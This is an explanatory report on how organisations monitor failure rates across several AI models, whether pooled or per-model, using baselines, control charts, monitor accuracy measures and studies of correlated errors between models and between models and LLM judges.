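# Monitoring AI outputs across all models or model by model, and whether oversight survives a change of model or vendor

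## What is monitored, and two ways to divide it up

AI monitoring measures how often an AI system's answers are wrong or harmful once people rely on it, and whether that frequency changes. An organisation with several models can apply the same rules to all their outputs, or it can monitor each model separately, with its own baseline and tests. The usual argument for monitoring all models together is that the system survives a change of model or vendor. Monitoring each model separately reveals more about that model, but the organisation has to rebuild much of the monitoring for the next one.

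An insurer might use three models from three vendors. One drafts letters to claimants, another summarises medical reports, and the third answers questions from staff. Every quarter the board wants to know how often "the AI" gives a harmful or wrong answer. If 1% of 30,000 letters, 2% of 20,000 summaries and 5% of 10,000 staff answers are bad, that makes 1,200 bad outputs in 60,000. The insurer can report a single rate of 2% or a separate rate for each model. Both reports are correct, but it is less clear which will still be meaningful next year, when one of the models is gone.

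### Versions, endpoints and baselines

The insurer is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses a model in its own work or product. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as everything after a system goes into at least partial operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, and the board's question falls mostly under functionality, meaning whether the system still works as intended.

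Ordinary software monitoring is not enough, because a system can stay available and return well-formed text while its answers get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. Detecting this requires an *output monitor*, which reads the answers and labels them. The monitor can be a rule, a classifier, a human reviewer or an *LLM judge*, which is a large language model (LLM) that scores another model's outputs. The labels depend on which problems the deployer is worried about. In *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, Gallagher and Kisiala propose that banks monitor validity, bias, toxicity and privacy, and an insurer could start from much the same list.

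A *baseline* is the rate or distribution against which the deployer compares later outputs. If 2% of summaries were wrong in the first quarter, 3% in the second may call for a closer look. Naveed and colleagues make choosing a baseline and an acceptable range the first step of monitoring, before anyone collects data. Practice seems to lag behind. At workshops that NIST held in 2025, participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and wanted agreed "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

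The baseline for summaries belongs to a particular *model version*, which is one fixed set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) together with the settings under which the vendor serves it. But the insurer's software calls an *endpoint*, the named address at which a vendor serves a model, and the version behind that address can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026 has several examples. Requests to the name gpt-5.6 go to a version called gpt-5.6-sol. The name chat-latest follows the model currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaced the version behind it on 24 June and again on 6 August. Google Cloud offers a similar alias for its Gemini models, which moves automatically to each new stable version.

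The system behind a model name can change even when the name looks fixed. In February, OpenAI changed its serving software to make GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, without changing the weights. In March, it repaired GPT-5.4's image-reading component, noting that quality might improve for some uses, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Both model names stayed the same. By the strict definition, each change produced a new version, and any deployer with an older baseline was then comparing it with a slightly different system.

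### Pooled or separate, outputs or internals

Monitoring arrangements differ in two ways that are often confused. The deployer can combine the results from all its models or keep each model's results separate. The monitor can read only inputs and outputs (*black-box*), or also the model's weights or internal states (*white-box*). These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

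In the simplest case, the insurer monitors only outputs and pools the results into a single figure. One LLM judge applies the same instructions to letters, summaries and staff answers, and the insurer reports a *pooled rate*, the share of outputs across all models that show a given failure. One participant in the NIST workshops wanted something similar for whole industries, an "abstraction layer" for security and monitoring that would work across providers.

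A monitor can also read only outputs and still track each model separately. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses AI to summarise hospital stays, turn conversations with patients into notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find missing information in each task, but too rarely to reveal a pattern. Grouping the flags across tasks shows that errors appear once the input exceeds a certain length. Kellogg and colleagues still want the primary monitoring to run separately for each LLM, because the models learned from different data that the hospital cannot inspect.

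Monitors with access to a model's internals usually use an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states to predict a property of its behaviour, such as whether the answer it is writing is unsafe. Each probe is specific to one model. Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a probe's decision rule refers to the coordinates of that model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and another model may have a different number of coordinates, or the same number with different meanings.

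Bakker and Louizos's own method covers the remaining combination, monitoring internals across models. Every model processes the same few hundred reference texts, called anchors, and the monitor describes each new text by how far its activations lie from those of each anchor. This gives every model a list of distances of the same length and in the same order, so a probe trained on one model can score another without new labels. They tested whether a probe could move between models, not whether its results could be pooled, but a deployer whose probe moves well could combine its flags for several models into one rate.

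The insurer may not be able to use either white-box arrangement, because a vendor's endpoint ordinarily returns only text and the activations stay with the vendor. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into model properties among the gaps in current monitoring. Bakker and Louizos worked with models such as Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. In practice, a deployer that rents all its models can choose only between monitoring pooled outputs and monitoring outputs sorted by model.

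### The two senses of "model-agnostic"

Researchers use "model-agnostic" for both of these distinctions. In the older sense, a model-agnostic method needs no access to a model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for explaining a model's predictions by treating it as a black box, which involves varying the input, observing how the output changes, and fitting a simple, readable model to the results. In the newer sense, a model-agnostic method does not depend on which model it is applied to.

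The two senses coincide for a black-box explainer, which is probably why few people separate them. *LEMON* (2026), by Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, describes a monitor that fits only one of them. It looks for "model-agnostic" features in attention maps, the internal record of how strongly a model weighs each earlier piece of text as it writes the next. This is white-box monitoring, yet the monitor runs on models that were not used to train it. A rule that counts refusals by searching for one vendor's stock refusal sentence is the opposite case. It needs no internal access, but it stops working when another vendor's model declines in different words.

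From here on, "model-agnostic" has only the second sense, and "black-box" means the first. *Model-agnostic monitoring* tracks outputs using rules, categories and thresholds that do not depend on which model produced the outputs. *Model-specific monitoring* tracks one identified model or version against its own baseline, tests or internals. A deployer can do both with the same labels if it records which model and version produced each output.

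### What can change

"A change of model" covers events of very different size.

| Change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Silent update | The version behind an endpoint, without an announcement; the name stays the same |
| Announced new version | The weights, and often default settings too; usually under a new name |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on chosen examples |
| Quantisation | The precision of the stored weights, for instance 8 bits per number in place of 16 |
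| Routing between models | Which model answers a given request, and so the mix of models in the stream |
| Retirement | Whether the model is available at all after a given date |
| Vendor switch | The model, the endpoint, the contract and the vendor's documentation, all at once |

Silent updates are harder to plan for than retirements, because no changelog mentions them. Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospitals may not always know when a vendor updates a model's weights. Retirements come with a date, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, though preview models may get as little as two weeks. The version gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months after the date in its name, so no baseline measured on it could stay in use longer than that. Fine-tuning does not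 extend this limit, because a fine-tuned model on OpenAI's platform shuts down with its base model.

Deployers also make changes, such as a reworded prompt or a new document collection. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, describes how small changes, including vendor updates, accumulate until an organisation is running a system that nobody has tested. It proposes sorting changes into minor and material, and requiring *revalidation*, a fresh measurement of how accurate the model or monitor is, for the material ones. Rates can also move when no model has changed, because users have started to ask different things. A deployer who sees only the rate cannot tell which of these has happened.

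### How accurate a monitor is

Monitors make mistakes too. If 20 of 1,000 outputs from the insurer are bad and a monitor flags 16 of those 20, its *sensitivity*, the share of bad outputs it catches, is 80%. Many papers call this recall. If the monitor also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good outputs, its *false-positive rate* is 5% and its *specificity*, the share of good outputs it leaves alone, is 95%.

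Despite these respectable-sounding numbers, only a quarter of the monitor's 65 flags are correct. An insurer that reported every flag as a failure would tell its board that the failure rate is 6.5% when it is actually 2%. The gap depends on the monitor's error rates, which the insurer can learn only by comparing the monitor's labels with answers it trusts. Such reference answers are scarce in live use, according to Rao and colleagues. LLM judges need the same check, and Kellogg and colleagues want each judge validated separately for every property it scores.

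Many monitors give each output a score rather than a verdict, and the deployer picks a threshold above which an output is flagged. Suppose two bad outputs score 0.7 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.45, the monitor catches one of the two bad outputs and wrongly flags one of the three good ones. At 0.35, it catches both bad outputs and still wrongly flags only one good one.

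*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. In the example, the bad output scores higher in five of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some results are measured from 0.5 rather than from 0. Bakker and Louizos report that their transferred probes keep, on average, at least 85% of the same-model AUROC above chance. A probe that reaches 0.90 on its own model is 0.40 above chance, and 85% of that is 0.34, so it would reach about 0.84 on another model.

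AUROC does not show whether a monitor's threshold still works after the model changes. Suppose that a new model arrives and every score in the example rises by 0.2. The ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But if the deployer keeps the threshold of 0.35, the monitor still catches both bad outputs and now flags two of the three good ones instead of one. It labels three of the five outputs correctly, down from four. It has become a *stale monitor*, one whose accuracy has fallen because the model it reads has changed. Bakker and Louizos also report recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is closer to practice but still assumes that someone has set the threshold to produce that rate on the new model.

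### The claim

Ribeiro and colleagues made an early argument for model-agnostic oversight. A team that commits to an interpretable model, they wrote, is locked in to that model and its kind of explanation. With model-agnostic explanations, they argued, switching to a new model is "trivial", and users keep the explanation format they know. They showed that one method could explain several quite different classifiers, but they did not report on a deployer that had switched models and checked whether its oversight still worked. Such evidence is also limited for monitoring in general. Among the 78 sources in which Naveed and colleagues found an approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

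The claim under test, applied here to monitoring rather than explanation, is that oversight tied to outputs survives a change of model. In the weaker version, the monitor still runs after the switch and its categories still make sense, since a wrong summary is wrong whichever model wrote it. Even this has exceptions, because the output monitor may itself be a vendor's model. OpenAI, for example, shut down its text-moderation models in October 2025 and sent their users to a successor. In the stronger version, the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate also hold for the new model, so a 2% reading means the same frequency of failure before and after the switch. The board needs the stronger version to compare one quarter with the next.

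## How pooled output monitoring works, and what pooling reveals and hides

A pooled monitor puts every answer from every model through the same steps. The deployer logs and labels each answer, counts the failures in each category and compares the counts with limits. A count outside the limits sets off an alert, and then someone has to find the cause.

### Logging and labelling

Deployers need to log more than prompts and answers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends also recording the IDs of retrieved documents, the arguments passed to any tools, users' approvals, the outputs of safety detectors and the model version. Each field gives the deployer another way to sort failures later. When a summary omits a diagnosis, the document ID may show that the search step fetched the wrong file and the model was not at fault. The model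 version matters most for pooling, because without it the deployer can calculate a pooled rate but can't break it down by version.

The choice of labeller strongly affects how many faults are caught. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this by inserting faults into the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. The checker also flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent was right to order nothing, but it had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.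 A labeller that reads only final answers would miss this kind of failure.

People can't read every output. Kellogg and colleagues suggest two tiers, in which LLM judges and other automated measures screen the outputs and people review the flagged ones. Human review removes false flags but can't recover failures the screening missed. To estimate how many were missed, people also have to read a random sample of unflagged outputs, which is slow because missed failures are rare. If 1% of outputs are bad and the screening catches 80% of them, only about one unflagged output in 470 is a missed failure.

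### Counting and setting limits

The deployer then counts failures in each category, such as missing information or toxic language, usually over a fixed period. For any one category, the pooled rate is

p = Σ wₘpₘ

where pₘ is model m's failure rate and wₘ is its share of the traffic. The insurer's 2% is half of 1% for letters, plus a third of 2% for summaries, plus a sixth of 5% for staff answers.

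*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests grouping similar interactions into classes when a category has few cases. This requires assuming that everything in a class means the same thing, and a pooled rate requires a similar assumption. A missing allergy in a medical summary and a missing date in a letter each count as one failure, unless the deployer has put them in separate categories or given them different weights.

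Even if no model changes, the failure rate will vary from week to week by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the baseline failure rate and n is the number of answers. With 30,000 answers a week and a baseline of 1%, the standard error is 0.057 percentage points, or about 17 failures around an expected 300.

A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factory work in the 1920s, plots the rate over time between two limits. The version for proportions, described in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, places the limits three standard errors above and below the centre line. Here the limits are 0.83% and 1.17%, so the chart raises no alarm between about 248 and 352 failures a week. For normally distributed data, chance alone puts a point outside such limits 0.27% of the time, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*,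 or about once in seven years of weekly points. NIST says the exact level depends on how much risk the organisation's managers will accept.

An error rate can stay within control limits and still be too high. The handbook pages after NIST's *What is a Sequential Sampling Plan?* distinguish control limits, which test whether a process is consistent, from specification limits, which test whether the product does its job. A model that gets 5% of staff answers wrong every week passes the first test but may fail the second. The insurer's board therefore needs a maximum acceptable error rate as well as a chart.

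The choice of centre line also matters when a model changes. A deployer can calculate the line from past data or set it at a standard chosen in advance. A line calculated from one model's data describes that model, while a standard such as "no more than 1% of summaries may omit a diagnosis" still makes sense for its successor. However, a point outside limits drawn around the standard may mean only that the new model has never met it.

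The standard-error formula also assumes that answers fail independently, which is often untrue of AI systems. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deployed model's outputs as a dependent process, because each answer is conditioned on earlier context and on what users and tools return. Suppose the 30,000 answers come in conversations of ten, and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The true standard error is then about 1.4 times the formula's figure, and false alarms come roughly every eight months instead of every seven years. Setting the limits from the observed variation in the weekly rate would avoid much of this problem.

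### Finding the cause

Naveed and colleagues reviewed the monitoring literature and found that detection is largely automated, while people still do much of the investigation and response. They also found no source that covered an entire production system, from data preparation to the application that uses the model's answers, so the cause of an alert may lie in a part that nobody monitors.

An analyst usually starts by sorting the failures by model version, task, input length and retrieved documents. Checking a suspicious group may then take few readings. In an example plan from NIST for distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 10% rate, the analyst draws answers from the group at random and reads them one at a time. The analyst concludes that the rate is 10% after two failures within the first 15 readings or three within the first 26, and that it is 1% after 24 readings without a failure.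 A comparable plan with a fixed sample needs 52 readings. Neither plan could distinguish 1% from 1.2%, which takes thousands of answers, so this method only helps once the analyst has narrowed the problem to a group with a high failure rate.

### What each kind of chart detects

The effect of pooling depends on what has changed. For example, a deployer's models might write 30,000 answers a week, with a baseline of 1% and limits at three standard errors.

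Suppose first that three models share the traffic equally and that a faulty update to their common document collection raises each model's rate to 1.2%. With 10,000 answers per model, the standard error is 0.10 points, so each rise is only 2.0 standard errors and none of the three charts triggers an alert. The pool has three times as many answers, so the same rise is 3.5 standard errors, which is enough to trigger an alert.

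These are expected values, and actual weekly values vary around them. The pooled chart would alert in about two weeks out of three. Any one model's chart would alert in about one week out of five, so at least one of the three would alert in nearly half of all weeks. But after an alert on a single model's chart, the analyst would check that model's prompts and settings, when the fault is in the documents.

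Now suppose that only one small model, with 3,000 answers a week, gets worse, and its failure rate rises from 1% to 1.6%. It produces 48 failures a week instead of 30, a rise of 3.3 standard errors, and its own chart alerts. The pooled count rises from 300 to 318, only 1.0 standard error. NIST says an ordinary control chart takes an average of 44 points to signal a shift of that size, so a weekly pooled chart could miss the problem for most of a year. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from one period to the next, needs about eight points at one of the settings that NIST lists. Even then, the deployer would have to work out which model was responsible.

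Finally, the pooled rate can rise even when no model has changed. Suppose one model fails on 0.5% of its answers and handles 80% of the traffic, while another fails on 2% and handles the rest. The pooled rate is 0.8%. If the deployer changes its routing so that the shares are 20% and 80%, the pooled rate jumps to 1.7%, far outside any limits, while each model's own rate stays the same. The alert is justified because people receive 510 bad answers a week instead of 240, but the deployer has no grounds to complain to either vendor about a decline in its model.

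| Change | Each model's own chart | Pooled chart |
|---|---|---|
| All three models rise from 1% to 1.2% | 2.0 standard errors up, silent | 3.5 standard errors up, alert |
| One model with a tenth of the traffic rises from 1% to 1.6% | 3.3 standard errors up, alert | 1.0 standard error up, silent |
| Two unchanged models swap traffic shares | No change, silent | 17.5 standard errors up, alert |

When all models have the same baseline, a simple rule predicts the results for rising failure rates. Let w be one model's share of the traffic. If every model gets worse by the same amount, the signal in the pool is 1/√w times as strong as the signal on that model's own chart. If only that model gets worse, the pooled signal is √w times as strong, so a model with a tenth of the traffic loses about two-thirds of its signal. Pooling therefore helps to the extent that models get worse together, and how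 often they do has to be established from data.

The figures above assume that every answer is labeled correctly. With the monitor from the earlier example, which catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, 5.75% of answers are flagged when the true failure rate is 1%. If the failure rate of all three models rises to 1.2%, the flagged share rises to 5.90%. This increase is only 1.1 standard errors, so the pooled chart does not signal either. Most of the flags are false, and random variation in their number hides the change.

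Human review of the flags would restore most of the signal. If reviewers correctly discard every false flag, the confirmed rate rises from 0.80% to 0.96%, or by 3.1 standard errors. They would have to read about 1,700 flagged answers a week. A deployer that pools its outputs to detect small changes has to plan for this review or find a monitor with far fewer false positives.

### Separating traffic from behaviour

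When the pooled rate moves, the deployer can calculate how much of the change comes from traffic and how much from the models' behaviour:

change in p = Σ (change in wₘ)(old pₘ) + Σ (new wₘ)(change in pₘ)

The first sum is the traffic part and the second is the behaviour part. Demographers have used splits of this kind since Evelyn Kitagawa published one in 1955. In the routing example, the traffic part is −0.6 × 0.5% plus 0.6 × 2%, or 0.9 points, and the behaviour part is zero. When three models with equal traffic all get worse, the traffic part is zero and the behaviour part is 0.2 points. In both cases the pooled chart raises an alert and the per-model charts don't, so the deployer needs the split to tell the cases apart.

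The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that next quarter the insurer's staff ask 4,000 questions instead of 10,000, while the number of letters grows from 30,000 to 36,000. All three models also get worse, with failure rates rising from 1% to 1.2% for letters, from 2% to 2.2% for summaries, and from 5% to 5.5% for staff answers. The pooled rate still falls from 2% to 1.82%, so a board that saw only that rate would think the models had improved. The traffic part is −0.40 points, because the model with the highest failure rate now produces a smaller share of the outputs, and the behaviour part is +0.22 points.

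The size of each part depends slightly on the convention. If the insurer uses the old shares and the new rates instead, it gets −0.43 and +0.25. Either convention is reasonable if the insurer uses it consistently. The formula also requires an old rate for every model, which a new model doesn't have.

A bigger difficulty is that models often do different work. In the routing example, suppose the 0.5% model answered easy questions and the 2% model hard ones, and that either model would fail on 0.5% of easy questions and 2% of hard ones. Moving 18,000 easy questions to the second model would then leave the pooled rate at 0.8%, but the second model's rate would fall from 2% to 0.875% because most of its questions would now be easy. The formula would give a traffic part of +0.9 points and a behaviour part of −0.9, as if the second model had greatly improved. To avoid this, the deployer has to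 treat each combination of model and task as a separate group, which again depends on what the log recorded.

### False alarms from many charts

A separate chart for every model and category would avoid many of these mixing problems, but it would produce more false alarms. With 20 models and 25 categories, the deployer has 500 charts. If each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm every week, together they produce an average of 1.35 false alarms a week, or about 70 a year. Pooling the models leaves 25 charts, which produce about one false alarm every 15 weeks.

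Even 1.35 false alarms a week is probably too low an estimate, because splitting the data leaves very small counts. With 30,000 answers, each of the 20 models writes 1,500. If 1% of those fail, spread evenly over the 25 categories, the expected count on each chart is 0.6 failures a week. The upper limit is then 2.9, so three failures trigger an alert, which happens by chance 2.3% of the time. The 500 charts would produce between 11 and 12 false alarms a week. NIST similarly warns that with an expected count of 0.8, the chance of exceeding the upper limit is 0.9%, several times what the normal curve predicts.

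Some analysts make charts more sensitive by adding rules, such as an alert after eight consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. NIST notes that one well-known set of rules increases false alarms from one in 371 points to about one in 92. Across 500 charts updated weekly, that rate would produce more than five false alarms a week, before any allowance for small counts.

Wider limits would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes. If counts were large enough for the normal curve to apply, limits of about 4.5 standard errors would bring the combined false-alarm rate of 500 charts back to that of one ordinary chart. But the small model's rise from 1% to 1.6% was only 3.3 standard errors, so it would fall within those limits. The deployer would lose much of the sensitivity to local problems that it had separated the charts to gain.

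Each separate chart also needs its own baseline. Shewhart's rule of thumb was not to call a process stable before seeing at least 25 samples taken under essentially the same conditions. He was writing about small samples of manufactured parts, but a deployer applying the rule to weekly points would need almost six months to set each baseline, more than a third of the time OpenAI keeps some model versions available (about sixteen months). Daily points would set a baseline sooner, but each would contain only a seventh of the data.

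### Pooling by capability

Kellogg and colleagues offer the most developed argument for pooling in medicine. Their proposal, *capability-based monitoring*, first circulated in November 2025 and was published in May 2026. They base it on a difference between LLMs and older medical AI. A hospital's sepsis predictor learns one task from one population, so its accuracy is bound to fall as patients change, and it makes sense to monitor each such model for that decline. An LLM was not trained for any particular hospital task or population, so Kellogg and colleagues argue that the hospital can't assume it will decline in the same way. Its performance varies instead with the prompts, the setting and how current its knowledge is.

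An LLM also uses the same abilities for many tasks, so if it handles long documents badly, every task that involves summarising them can be affected. Kellogg and colleagues therefore want hospitals to group tasks by capability, such as summarisation, translation or information extraction, and to monitor each group together. In one of their examples, grouping the flags from three summarisation tasks links the errors to long inputs, and the remedy is a step that shortens the input for all three. In another, a rare word fragment repeated many times in one patient's notes triggers biased language. Simulations confirm that the other summarisation tasks share the weakness, and the hospital installs one input filter for all of them.

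Both examples are illustrations. Kellogg and colleagues ask the reader to "envision" the hospital and report no counts, error rates or trial. Statistically, grouping three tasks of equal volume and equal baseline, all affected to the same degree, would give a signal 1.7 times as strong as one task's. A rise of 2 standard errors in each task would then trigger an alert, but a rise of 1.5 would not. If the weakness affected only one of the three tasks, grouping would make it harder to detect.

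More importantly for a deployer with several models, Kellogg and colleagues pool across tasks, not across models. They want primary monitoring on "a per-LLM basis", and when one model shows a weakness, they want related models tested for it. This makes sense for their own example, because the input length at which summaries begin to lose information probably differs between models. Pooling several models would blur the threshold that made the cause visible. Their argument therefore supports shared categories and a shared log, but gives little support to a single rate for all models.

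Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compiled a full list of capabilities and that the thresholds for an alert remain undefined. They would keep individual oversight for high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations without a human check. Central monitoring may respond more slowly to each department's needs, and a hospital has to make sure that a failure comes from the LLM and not from the software around it. The researchers also suggest keeping example inputs for every workflow, so that the hospital can check whether several tasks share a failure and whether the fix works for them.

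### One log, two levels

A deployer can keep a single log, with the same labels for every model, and draw two sets of charts from it. One set has a chart for each category, pooled across all models, and the other has a chart for each model, pooled across all categories. With 25 categories and 20 models, that makes 45 charts, which would produce about one false alarm every eight weeks if each had the usual 0.27% false-alarm rate. The deployer examines the 500 individual combinations of category and model only after one of the 45 charts signals an alarm.

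With this arrangement, the pooled charts detect a small decline that all the models share, the model charts detect a decline in a single model, and the traffic split shows a change in routing. The deployer also keeps the records it needs to redraw its groups when a new model arrives.

Some problems still go undetected at both levels. Suppose one model's failures in one category rise fivefold, from an expected 0.6 a week to 3. The extra 2.4 failures are less than one standard error on either the model's chart, where about 15 a week are expected, or the category's, where about 12 are. Missing such a rise hardly matters if the failures are missing commas, but if they are wrong drug doses, the deployer should have someone investigate every confirmed case without waiting for a chart to alert.

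Other failures go uncounted because nobody defined a category for them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites an empirical study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in production. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A deployer that counted only wrong answers would have seen a stable system, whether or not it pooled outputs across models.

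A deployer can notice such changes by comparing whole distributions of responses instead of failure rates. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* proposes recording a model's baseline responses and measuring the distance between them and later responses. Comparing responses with those from the previous period is good for spotting sudden jumps, but a slow drift can pass every such comparison and still add up to a large change, which only a comparison with the original baseline will show. That baseline describes how one model answers, so this part of the monitoring is model-specific even when the deployer needs only the model's outputs to do it.

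## How far different models fail alike

A pooled chart detects a change sooner than separate charts only when several models get worse together. This could happen because vendors train their models on overlapping collections of public text, and a deployer often gives all its models the same documents and instructions. But vendors also use their own training methods and release updates at different times.

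Researchers have mostly studied the slightly different question of whether two models give wrong answers to the same questions at one point in time. The answer matters for pooling because inputs change. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of long documents and 1% of short ones. If long documents grow from a tenth of the traffic to a fifth, both failure rates rise from 1.9% to 2.8%, and the rise shows up sooner in a pooled chart than in either model's own. But when a vendor updates one of the models, the other stays the same, no matter how many errors they shared before.

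### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions for each group. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

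Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance level to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. As a share of the possible agreement above chance, the two results are close, at 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for Hugging Face.

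Having the same vendor added only 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two average models. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between one Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

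Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also counts correct answers and the probability a model assigns to each option. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracy as the real ones but answered independently. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right on 64% of questions by chance, and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

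Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Groups with more accurate models had higher average CAPA. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, but if the trend has continued, a deployer that upgrades all its models also makes them more alike.

### Hard questions or similar models

Neither chance level accounts for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of both. If their errors are independent within each group, both models will be wrong on 25% of questions. The usual calculation gives only 16%, because it uses each model's overall error rate of 40%.

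In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) added question difficulty to the baseline and reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found in a preliminary analysis that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the baseline will hide the similarity. They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The excess correlation fell to almost nothing, although these models probably share much of their design and training. It rose again as they added models from other vendors. They could not tell whether the Helm models are truly alike. On Hugging Face,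 the models clustered by developer and model family, which they took as evidence of some real similarity.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, asking every question five times. Their baseline allows for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. They also measured how different two models' writing is, using a compression program that detects patterns common to both texts. Excess agreement, on a scale like CAPA's, averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among the least similar. The baseline still assumes that each model's errors are independent across questions, so question difficulty may account for part of both figures.

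A deployer doesn't need to resolve this dispute before pooling. If long medical files are hard for every model, more long files will raise every failure rate, and the pooled chart will show it. The dispute matters more when the deployer chooses a remedy. Shortening the files should help if length is the problem, whereas a weakness in one family of models may require switching to a model from another family.

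### Shared failures on different tasks

The overlap between models' errors varies greatly by task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 forecasting questions that already had answers. The errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 questions of another kind, reports a correlation of only 0.12 for Claude and Gemini.

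Spiro's correlation of 0.74 is high partly because of how he measured errors. He subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every event. The models may also be alike to some degree, since human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to research that Spiro cites. But 0.74 overstates how alike they are.

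A second vendor helps somewhat on office work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gave 615 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The best of the three averaged 88.4%. Taking the highest-scoring answer to each question would have raised this to 92.8%, recovering less than 40% of the marks the best model lost. All three models scored 70% or less on 43 of the questions (7%).

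Models' failures can overlap heavily on unusual cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult patient cases, and all seven missed the second fracture on one hip X-ray. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. Across all verdicts, pairs of systems agreed 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent. The benchmark concentrates on edge cases where leading models fail, so these figures don't show how common such failures are in ordinary practice.

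Sometimes models appear to fail together because correct answers were marked wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same answer and were marked wrong on six of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of those six answers were correct, but the grader had not recognised their format. When every model's failure rate rises in the same week, the deployer should therefore check the labels before looking for a fault in the models.

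### Judges that share the models' errors

An LLM judge can make the same mistakes as the model it scores. Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted every error they shared with those models. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own vendor. The judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves.

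Goel and colleagues found a similar bias with free-text answers, which nine judges marked right or wrong without an answer key. Models that were more similar to a judge by CAPA got higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84 across 39 models. This was partly because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%.

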